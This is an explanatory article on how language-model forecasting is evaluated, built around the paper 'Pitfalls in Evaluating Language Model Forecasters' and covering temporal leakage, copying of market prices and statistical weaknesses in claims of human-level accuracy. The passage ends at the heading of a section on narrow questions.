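# "Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters" and the claim that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters

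## The claims of human-level forecasting and the paper that questioned them

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events, such as an election result or a rocket launch, by weighing evidence rather than extrapolating a series of numbers. People compete at it in tournaments and on websites. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it. Several papers in 2024 reported that the models had come close to human accuracy or passed it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argued that the tests behind these reports are hard to trust.

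The four authors, who work in Zurich and Tübingen, see two groups of problems. First, information about the outcome can reach the model during the test, for instance when a search engine returns an article written after the event. Second, even a good score on a test without such leaks may not carry over to real forecasting, because the model may have copied human forecasts or made a lucky bet on one big event, or the questions may have been too narrow to show much.

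"Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters" does not show that the flaws it describes changed any published result, and it acknowledges having no proof that they would lower anyone's performance claims. It argues that a model could have reached its score through a shortcut and that the tests cannot rule this out, so the score does not establish that the model forecasts as well as people do. It also acknowledges that some flaws may leave the ranking of models unchanged, since a question that gives away its answer does so for every model, though some models may exploit this more than others.

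Paleka and colleagues' paper first appeared in May 2025, and ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published it in 2026 with the same two-part argument. *Evaluating Forecasting is More Difficult than Other LLM Evaluations*, a near-identical position paper from ICML 2025, another such conference, is worded more strongly. Its abstract says the flaws "can lead to overly optimistic assessments", while the ICLR abstract says they "can raise concerns". The milder wording fits the evidence better, given what the authors admit about proof.

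### Keeping score

A forecasting question concerns a future event and comes with fixed rules for deciding the answer. The forecaster responds with a probability. A typical example, from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. A "yes" required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power.

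The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. For an event that happens, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, one of 70% scores 0.09 and one of 90% scores 0.01. If the event does not happen, the 90% forecast scores 0.81, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty. A forecaster who knows nothing can always score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

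Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions means little. In Halawi and colleagues' data, the combined human forecasts scored 0.104 on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 0.200 on questions from the betting site Manifold, and much of that gap may come from differences between the questions rather than between the forecasters.

Those human figures are crowd forecasts. A crowd forecast combines the forecasts of many people, either through an aggregate like the one Metaculus computes or through the price on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. It is usually more accurate than most of the individuals in the crowd, because their errors partly cancel. A superforecaster, by contrast, is a person selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, originally in tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

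Researchers can test a model's forecasting in two ways. In a live test, they record its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, then wait, often for months. In a backtest, they ask the model to forecast events whose outcomes they already know, as if from a past date. Most of the early claims came from backtests because these give results immediately.

### Four claims from 2024

Four papers drew most of the attention, and FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticized all of them. Nikos Bosse and three colleagues published the post on 12 September 2024. FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems, and they disclose at the top that much of their own work would be worthless if a simple program around a language model could outdo people. They corrected the post twice in its first week, once to withdraw a misreading. Most of their objections are arithmetic or readings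 of the papers that anyone can check, so the conflict of interest matters less than it otherwise would. Paleka and colleagues cite the post among the earlier work they expand on.

Halawi and colleagues made the most modest of the four claims and built the most elaborate system. A language model writes search queries, news services return articles, and a second model discards the irrelevant ones and summarises the rest. Two versions of GPT-4, one trained further on reasoning that had beaten the crowd on earlier questions, then produce six forecasts, which the system averages after trimming the extremes. They backtested the system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five platforms, simulating forecasts on up to five dates per question. It scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd.

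Whether that counts as "near" depends on the comparison. FutureSearch, which rated this paper the best of the four, pointed out that its authors elsewhere describe a lead of 0.02 as large. The paper's best model without any news scored 0.208, so searching, prompting and training together closed about half the gap between a bare model and the crowd.

Halawi and colleagues also reported that the system beats the crowd in some settings. Its clearest lead came when it answered only if the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question was at one of its earlier dates, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On those forecasts, 22% of the total, it scored 0.240 against the crowd's 0.247. Both scores are close to the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, so neither did much better than guessing. The researchers sensibly chose the conditions on a separate set of questions.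 But they call the lead significant at 1.5 standard errors, when the usual threshold is about two, and they say their standard errors are probably too small. Mixing the system's forecasts into the crowd's, with four times the weight on the crowd, improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146, which is more persuasive evidence that the system added useful information.

Hsieh, Fu and Chen (2024), in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, reported a Brier score slightly better than the crowd's. They gave GPT-4o tools to search Google and run simulations, and tested it on 201 Manifold questions, which they collected with the market prices on 15 April 2024. The median of three runs scored 0.169 and the market 0.172. A difference of 0.003 on 201 questions is well within chance. They also claimed higher accuracy (the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%), but this claim rests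 on the mean of the three runs, which was 73.9% against the market's 73.8%. The accuracy of the median, which produced the 0.169 Brier score, was 72.4%.

FutureSearch also doubted the human side of this comparison. Questions closing within weeks on Manifold probably attracted few traders, and an earlier comparison on shared questions had found Metaculus clearly more accurate than Manifold. FutureSearch also criticized the paper's sample forecast, which does look bad. The question was whether the cryptocurrency Ether would close above $3,700 on 30 April 2024. The system assumed a 30% chance from history, moved it to 35% for recent news, guessed 40% for volatility after noting that it lacked precise modelling tools, and averaged the three. Plain GPT-4o, working from price counts it had openly made up, answered 10%. Ether did not close above $3,700. One example cannot show how the system did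 on average, but this one makes it less convincing that reasoning and tools explain its performance, as the paper's title suggests.

The boldest claim came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) presented FiveThirtyNine, a bot consisting of GPT-4o, a search engine and an engineered prompt. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus events, its accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with the crowd's 87.0%. Phan and colleagues call the bot "superhuman" because it does about as well as a crowd, and crowds outdo nearly all individuals. FutureSearch would reserve the word for a system that consistently beats the crowd on many randomly chosen questions.

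Accuracy is also a crude measure for this claim, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. FutureSearch added that the bot beat the crowd only when its makers adjusted its probabilities after the fact, and asked how the crowd would have done with the same adjustment.

Danny Halawi, lead author on the 914-question backtest, raised a more damaging objection. According to participants in the online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, he ran the Center's own code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Halawi and others suspected that outcomes had leaked into the original test. One participant wanted a second check before trusting the rerun, and a member of the Metaculus team offered to cover the model costs if the Center entered its bot in a live tournament.

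### Thirty-one questions and a wide margin

Leakage cannot explain the fourth result, because nobody knew the outcomes when the models made their forecasts. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models between October 2023 and January 2024. It asked each model every question three times within 48 hours of the question's opening, and took the median of all the answers. The models' median scored 0.20 and the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters scored 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85).

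With only 31 questions, the authors' test would probably have found no significant difference even if the people were better. Given the spread of scores in the paper, the two averages would have had to differ by about 0.08 to be significantly different. The test would almost certainly have missed a shortfall of 0.03, the size Halawi and colleagues measured.

Failing to find a difference does not show equality, so Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test, which they had not registered in advance. Such a test needs a margin, the largest gap that still counts as equal. They used a conventional "medium" effect size, equal to 0.081 on the Brier scale, and found the two crowds equivalent within that margin, though they noted that these bounds are "quite wide".

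FutureSearch calculated that the margin for counting as equal to the human crowd was 0.081. Since the crowd scored 0.19, the limit was 0.271. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 and would therefore count as the crowd's equal. The margin is also larger than the advantage of superforecasters. In figures from Tetlock's own organisation, their combined forecasts averaged 0.146 and those of all participants on its public site averaged 0.195, a gap of 0.049.

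The first example is slightly unfair statistically, because passing an equivalence test takes more than a measured gap inside the margin. The data must also make a gap outside the margin implausible. The forecaster that always answers 50% would probably fail that test on 31 questions, but it would pass on a few hundred. The margin is therefore too wide to support a claim of human-level skill, since with enough data a forecaster that knows nothing would count as matching the crowd.

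Two of the FutureSearch authors, Lawrence Phillips and Peter Mühlbacher, also helped find a coding error in the equivalence test, and Schoenegger and colleagues thank them for it in the preprint. In the abstract of the version that *Science Advances* published in November 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues call the model crowd "statistically indistinguishable" from the human one and no longer use the word "equivalent". The new phrase is accurate, but with so few questions, even forecasters of different skill could easily be statistically indistinguishable.

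### Crowds, superforecasters and ForecastBench

All four papers compare models with crowds rather than superforecasters, and the choice of comparison can change the result. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best of them appeared to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

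The significance of matching a crowd's accuracy also depends on the crowd. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the aggregate of all its forecasters beat aggregates of only the best five, ten or thirty, so matching that crowd would be a real achievement. A thinly traded market on Manifold is much easier to match. In September 2024, FutureSearch estimated that AI systems could already beat average and even some experienced forecasters, but that none was likely to be near the crowd or the top 2% on Metaculus.

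*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same period, was designed to include superforecasters and avoid backtesting. It uses an automatically updated set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. Halawi and two co-authors from the 914-question backtest worked on it, as did Tetlock. Half of the questions in each round are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half are dataset questions, such as whether a company's share price will be higher on a given date than it is today, which a program generates from a template and a data series.

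ForecastBench opens a new round every two weeks. It scores forecasts on dataset questions against the data. On market questions, according to slides by the team behind ForecastBench (2025), it scores them against the current crowd forecast until the real outcome is known. The overall score is the average of the dataset score and the market score. One group of superforecasters took part, in 2024, and their median forecast scored 0.118 on 422 dataset questions and 0.074 on 76 market questions, or 0.096 overall. The median forecast of a group from the general public scored 0.121. Because the two scores have equal weight, each market question in that comparison counted more than five times as much as a dataset question.

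According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, "tournament" entries receive the current market forecast before giving their own, while "baseline" entries do not. On dataset questions, the models receive the latest value of the series. The institute, which runs the benchmark, has also had to stop ranking by plain Brier scores because forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions.

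Paleka and colleagues had reservations about ForecastBench's templates and market prices, but they judged it cleaner than competing benchmarks, with fewer obvious signs of leaked outcomes. A 2026 claim that AI matches superforecasters is based on this benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) covers Metaculus's own live comparisons up to May 2026, in which professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots.

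## How information about the outcome gets into a backtest

Temporal leakage occurs when a forecaster in a backtest receives information from after the simulated forecast date. Paleka and colleagues describe leaks through the choice of questions, search results and the model's training data. Later studies have measured some of these leaks and found that their sizes vary a good deal.

### Questions that give away their answers

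Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, and can grade your answer immediately. You should say yes, however unlikely you previously thought it was, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that the answer is no.

Paleka and colleagues point out that backtests can contain the same clue. For example, someone might have asked on a forecasting site in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. Researchers running a backtest in 2025 need questions with known answers, so they could use this one only because she had died. With the date of the test, a model could answer "no" without any information about her health.

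Halawi and colleagues' test questions had all resolved by January 2024, but some had much later deadlines. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early like this and could be answered without forecasting. In a set by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, at least 10% could.

A leak affecting 3.8% of the questions cannot have had much effect. If a model went from 50% to complete confidence in the right answer on all of those questions, its average Brier score would improve by less than 0.01, and Halawi and colleagues' system was 0.030 behind the crowd. To exploit the leak, the model would also have to work out that it was in a backtest and roughly when the backtest was run. The remedy, which leaves fewer questions, is to use a question only after every possible answer could have been checked. In the Queen's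 case, that means waiting until 2026.

The problem is worse when researchers write the questions after the event. To get more questions, some have a language model turn news articles into questions that someone might have asked beforehand. But news is mostly about things that happened. A newspaper reports that schools in Nevada are closing, but not that schools in Washington are open as usual. One question that Hui Dai and colleagues generated from daily news was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have put this near 0% before the event, but anyone who knows that the question came from a news article should say yes.

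Other questions are missing from the backtest. If a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue that autumn. That would have been a good question to ask in 2024, and the answer would have been zero.

To test how well such shortcuts work, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. It was given no news and was too old to contain the outcomes. On Dai and colleagues' four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, its accuracy reached as high as 80%. (The paper's main text calls these yes-or-no questions, but the appendix that describes the test gives four options.) When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the question generator with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still got 55%. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platforms,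 balanced so that guessing gets 50%, it got only 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

The 2024 claims were all based on questions from such platforms, so this shortcut probably did little to raise the scores behind them. A high score on questions generated from news is much harder to trust. Paleka and Tramèr had earlier built a set of such questions and added slightly altered versions with the opposite answers. They now consider that only a partial fix, because many of the questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

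### Searches with a date limit

Most forecasting systems search for news, since a model's training data ends well before the events it is asked to forecast. In a backtest, researchers restrict the search to pages from before the date the forecast is supposed to be made, but later information often gets through. The search engine may have the wrong date for a page, the publisher may have updated the text without changing the date, or an old article may have new headlines in its sidebar. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October 2024.

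An old, unaltered page can still leak information if later events have moved it up the search rankings. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020, the second result was an article about the Electoral College. Few people connected that date with US politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently showed the city's virology institute. These examples are only suggestive, because nobody can check what the search engine would have returned in 2018. A comparison supports them somewhat. A search for "October 7", limited to before 2022, returned results about conflict in the Middle East, while one for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned nothing about a battle.

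*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such leaks are. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, the researchers set the search's date limit to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages from Google. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded how much each page revealed about the outcome. Its grades matched human grades on 76% of the 134 pages that people also graded, and most of the mismatches were one grade apart.

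On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with major leaked information, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These shares would be lower for a system that opened ten pages than for one that opened a hundred. About a third of pages contained some later information. That share was nearly half for questions from 2021 and 2022 and just over a quarter for 2025, presumably because publishers had less time to update those pages.

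Some of these leaks would get past a careful filter. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

El Lahib and colleagues also tested how much the leaks help a forecaster, using gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that had major leaks (the abstract gives 0.10), where lower is better. That is a large improvement, but they had chosen these 93 questions because at least one page revealed the answer, and the model did not have to find the leaks among dozens of clean pages.

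If the same improvement applied only to the 41% of questions with an answer on Google, the average score across the whole backtest would improve by about 0.055. This is a rough upper estimate, but even a tenth of it would exceed the 0.003 by which Hsieh and colleagues' system, which searched Google, beat the market.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leaks in the models' reasoning instead. They split each written explanation into individual claims, checked when each claim became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. They tested three models on 827 questions that resolved after all three training cutoffs. When the models couldn't search, leaked claims made up less than 1% of the reasoning. When they could use date-limited search, the share was 17% to 18.5%, all of which must have come from the search results. On older questions,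 whose outcomes the models might also have memorised, search multiplied the leaked share by 2.5 to 4.7.

Their remedy is to discard every claim that a checking program cannot confirm dates from before the limit, and to forecast from the rest. On the older questions, this cut the leaked share to below 2% and worsened the Brier score by at most 0.015. On the newer questions, the leaked share was still about 3% to 4%. The true figures may be higher, because the remedy and the measurement use much the same method to detect leaks.

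Discarding pages with obvious leaks, as Phan and colleagues did, can also make the task too easy. Before it was updated, a discarded page may have contained evidence for the wrong outcome, which a real forecaster would have read. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a stored collection of old pages instead, ideally with a ranking method that is as old as the pages or too simple to reflect later events.

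Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built such a collection for *Hindcast* from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, saved at the time of posting. For each of 216 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, their system could read only posts and comments written up to the day before the market closed. Searching this archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. So search can help without leaks, although El Lahib and colleagues' clean pages made almost no difference. But *Hindcast* includes only questions for which a language model, after being told the outcome, found strong evidence for it in the archive. This selection favours search, so the gain on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

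### Training cutoffs

A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Researchers usually guard against this by testing the model only on events after its training cutoff. AI companies publish cutoff dates to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and do not guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may cover only the main training data, not user feedback the company collected afterwards.

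Paleka and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, for which OpenAI states a cutoff of October 2023. They asked the model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. In a footnote they concede that this may not be a leak, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit and the model could have guessed the day.

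"Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters" recommends leaving a gap of a few months after a model's stated training cutoff or, more strictly, using only events after the model's release. Both rules are becoming harder to follow because companies now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster, which leaves less time for questions to resolve.

Another common safeguard is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, it may be remembering them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, August 2026) showed that this check does not work. The paper tested five leading models only on ForecastBench market questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. It then split each model's questions into an earlier and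 a later half. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 relative to the crowd, and so failed the check.

The likely reason is that a model's knowledge goes out of date. Its knowledge is closer to current a month after its cutoff than a year after, so it may legitimately forecast better soon after the cutoff. On questions from before the cutoff, fresh knowledge and memorised outcomes both improve the score. If a model scores 0.15 on those questions, it might have scored the same without leakage, or leakage might have improved its score from 0.25. Zhang and Stadie prove that the forecasts and outcomes alone cannot show which is true, however many questions there are. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage.

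They also worked out how much a partial leak is worth. Let *p* be the honest forecast and *y* the outcome (1 or 0), and suppose that the leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from *p* to *y*:

- The new forecast is (1 − *w*)*p* + *wy*.
- Its error is (1 − *w*)(*p* − *y*), so its Brier score is (1 − *w*)²(*p* − *y*)².
- The honest score was (*p* − *y*)², so the gain is [1 − (1 − *w*)²](*p* − *y*)², which equals *w*(2 − *w*)(*p* − *y*)².

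With *w* = 0.5, the factor *w*(2 − *w*) is 0.75, so a leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome gives 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. For example, if the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, the honest score was 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast to 70% lowers the score to 0.09. The formula also implies that leaks matter most where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong.

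All this assumes that the leak moves the forecast towards the actual outcome. To test the rule, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on nearly identical documents about 988 questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The rule predicted these gains fairly well, except on the hardest questions, where it overestimated them.

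Evaluators need an outside reference to measure leakage in an ordinary model, such as a reliably known training cutoff. Accuracy from actual forecasting should decline gradually as events get further from the training data, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden drop in accuracy there is therefore evidence of leakage, though it measures only the leakage close to that date.

The other reference is a control model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes but whose knowledge goes out of date in a similar way. If the suspect model's score worsens by 0.05 across its cutoff and the control's by 0.03 on the same questions, the remaining 0.02 is leakage. The control has to be well chosen. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, the estimate for one model rose to 0.055, while a better-matched control showed no significant leakage.

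With matched controls, they found no significant leakage in any of five models that would have looked suspicious under the simple comparison. A separate analysis showed a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff, but with only 60 questions on the earlier side. They conclude that researchers can keep using backtests if they have one defensible reference. That seems right for large leaks, but the tests with matched controls could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10, and many claims of parity depend on much smaller differences. The method also assumes a model without search, so it doesn't measure leaks from the web.

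### The AIA Forecaster

The most careful attempt to deal with leakage in a claim of superforecaster parity came from the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents search the news and forecast independently. Another agent investigates their disagreements, and a formula then moves the probability away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. Bradly Stadie, one of the paper's two lead authors, also co-wrote both Zhang studies described above.

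In a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). These scores weight every question equally. Under ForecastBench's own weighting, the same human forecasts scored 0.096.

Memorised outcomes are probably not a big problem here. The system used OpenAI's o3. Alur and colleagues give its cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another, but both dates are before the first outcomes. The system would still fail the strict rule, because OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after many of the questions had resolved.

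Search is the greater worry. One search with a date limit of July 2024 returned a company's share price from July 2025, and another returned a chess player's results from the following winter. ForecastBench includes questions about share prices and chess ratings, so pages like these can contain the answers. Alur and colleagues blocked some of the worst pages and used a language model to look for leaks in 4,411 search results. The model flagged 5.35% of them, mostly wrongly. After checking 502 results by hand, they estimated that 1.65% of all results contained leaks.

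This estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample, three times their share of the full set, which makes the language model look better at catching leaks than it was. The model missed 9 leaks among the sample's 421 unflagged results. At that rate, it would have missed about 89 in the full set, compared with the 26 that Alur and colleagues estimate, and the total leak rate would be about 3%.

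More importantly, a leak rate of 1.65% of results can affect a much larger share of questions, because a system may read many results for each one. If it read 50 results per question, and each had an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, about 56% of questions would have at least one leak (1 − 0.9835^50). With ten results, the share would be about 15%. The report does not give the real number, and leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower the share.

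When Alur and colleagues ran their system with gpt-oss-120b on another set of questions, about 17% of its news queries leaked information about outcomes, affecting 57% of the benchmark. The model had appeared to be the best they tried, but they called its score a mirage and concluded that it was better than the others at exploiting leaks. El Lahib and colleagues used the same model as their forecaster, so their experiment may overstate how much other models gain from leaked pages.

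Alur and colleagues checked how much the leaks mattered in their main backtest, using a version of the system without the final adjustments, which scored 0.1159. Leaving out everything the language model had flagged gave 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags gave 0.1166. Both changes are small, even compared with the 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters. This is decent evidence that the leaks they caught did not produce the result, but weaker evidence about the leaks they missed. They call the second check a worst case, but it kept the forecasts on questions with fewer than five flags, and a single leaked page can reveal an answer.

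To avoid leakage altogether, they also ran a live test in August 2025 on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed by August 26. The system scored 0.1002 on these and the market price scored 0.1111, a difference too small to be significant with so few markets. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, worse than answering 50% every time, so searching did help on these questions. No superforecasters took part, so the claim of parity with them still rests on the backtest.

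## Why a high benchmark score may not show forecasting skill

A live test keeps outcomes from leaking, but a model can still score high on one without being good at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues describe four reasons, all of which also apply to backtests.

### Copying the crowd

Since May 2023, people on Manifold have been betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model asked this question could find the market price through search, or remember it from training, and repeat it as its forecast. It would then score about as well as the crowd, but only because it had copied the crowd's forecast.

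On ForecastBench, the prompts for tournament models include the market price, so the models can copy it without searching. In 2025 the best model on market questions was GPT-4.5, ahead of several newer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. The institute concluded that copying the market price "reveals little about underlying capabilities". A model with web access could do better by copying current prices, since those in the prompts are typically ten days old.

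Seeing the market price also helped earlier models. In Karger and colleagues' 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions with the price and 0.133 without it. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 in both cases.

People who forecast on Metaculus or Manifold can also see the crowd's forecast, and they should take it into account. But they have a reason to improve on it, since on a prediction market they profit only if they do. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks measure a forecaster's edge over the crowd, meaning the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's. A model that exactly copies the crowd's forecast has an edge of zero, so evaluators could safely show that forecast to every model.

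This remedy doesn't change how the models rank. If the crowd scores 0.08 and two models score 0.09 and 0.10 on the same questions, the models' edges are −0.01 and −0.02, so the first model still ranks higher. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, proves this in general and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The edge is still useful because it shows whether even the best model beats the market price.

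Dominus, a pseudonymous forum writer, used ForecastBench's public data and scoring code in *The Copier Line* (2026) to calculate the edge for 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. After correction for running 527 tests at once, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

The post describes this as losing to the price the forecasters "were shown", but the tests used the market price on the day forecasts were due, when the price in the prompts was ten days old. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843 (lower is better), so the tests were stricter than the headline suggests. Dominus estimates that 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying the older price. The other quarter did better, though this count doesn't show how many of them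 were just lucky.

Before the correction, two entries beat even the newer price. A system from Cassi AI had an edge of 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast had an edge of 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had singled it out in July 2026 for outranking the superforecasters on market questions. If someone picks an entry for its high score and then tests it on largely the same data, luck can still explain the result.

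The figures agree with the published leaderboard where the two can be compared. ForecastBench now reports the index 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the adjusted Brier score. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. For market questions, *B* is the market's average score, 0.0769 in August 2026, minus the forecaster's edge. The formula gives 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi, which match the leaderboard figures Dominus quotes. Copying the price in the prompt would give about 70.9.

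ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Across 30 such runs, Dominus found a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. So even with the price, these models typically did worse than if they had just repeated it. However, these runs use simple prompts, while the best systems search the web and combine several models.

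A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that the market price lacks. To measure this, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* combined forecasts with the price and calculated how much the log score improved. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and values closer to zero are better. Across the 25 rounds, the models' forecasts improved it by an average of 0.0012, with no upward trend from 2024 to 2026. The superforecasters' forecasts, available for only one round, improved it by 0.091. These improvements mean that the probability given to the actual outcome rose by a typical factor of 1.001 with the models' forecasts and 1.095 with the superforecasters'.

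That comparison probably overstates the superforecasters' advantage. The preprint appears to use the older price, which scored 0.131 on 56 of their questions. The newer price scored 0.100 on the 57 questions Dominus used from the same round. The superforecasters' lead was 0.044 over the older price but only 0.017 over the newer one. They had nine days to work on the questions and could have seen the price move, so some of their apparent advantage over the older price may have come from information already in the newer one.

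None of this proves that a particular model copied the market price. A good forecaster's estimate will often be close to an accurate market price, especially because about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so nobody else knows whether their systems used the price. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

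### Betting on one hidden event

Suppose that in September 2024 a model had to forecast a hundred political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers would depend on who won the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability under both possible winners and average the two. A gambler could pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to win. If that candidate did win, the gambler would probably beat the honest forecaster overall.

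Paleka and colleagues give a simpler version with coins. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if tails, a 2/3 chance of tails. Before any of these later flips are seen, the probability of heads on each one is 1/2, but the gambler always gives heads a probability of 2/3.

If the later flips favour heads, the gambler's expected log score per flip is (2/3) ln(2/3) + (1/3) ln(1/3), or about −0.64. If they favour tails, it is (1/3) ln(2/3) + (2/3) ln(1/3), or about −0.87. The honest forecaster's score is ln(1/2), or about −0.69, in both cases.

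| Forecaster | Flips favour heads | Flips favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler, always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Honest, always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The gambler does worse on average but, with enough flips, beats the honest forecaster about half the time. If a second gambler always bets on tails, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly win and the honest forecaster will finish second. Brier scores give the same order: 0.222 for the gambler who guessed right, 0.25 for the honest forecaster and 0.333 for the gambler who guessed wrong.

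Adding questions from the same period doesn't help, because they all depend on the same hidden coin, but adding periods does. Over four long periods, each with its own hidden coin, the gambler would have to guess all four correctly to have the better average, a chance of 1 in 16. Each period also needs its own simulated forecast date. Otherwise one unknown, such as the 2024 election, could affect every period.

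Some human forecasters gamble like this. The winner of a 2022 contest said they chose answers to maximise their chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each forecast. Paleka and colleagues had no evidence that language models do the same, and doubted that the models were consistent enough across questions to do it.

A model could still benefit without trying to, if its leanings happen to suit the period. Among hundreds of models with different leanings about the economy or an election, such a model may come first with a score that exaggerates its skill. The usual significance tests may not detect this. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their tests treat questions as independent and may overstate confidence in the results, though they expect the variety of sources to keep the problem small. Dominus also resampled questions as if they were independent. All 57 of the superforecasters'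 questions in that analysis came from a single round in July 2024, so the reported p-value of 0.017 may be too low.

### Narrow questions

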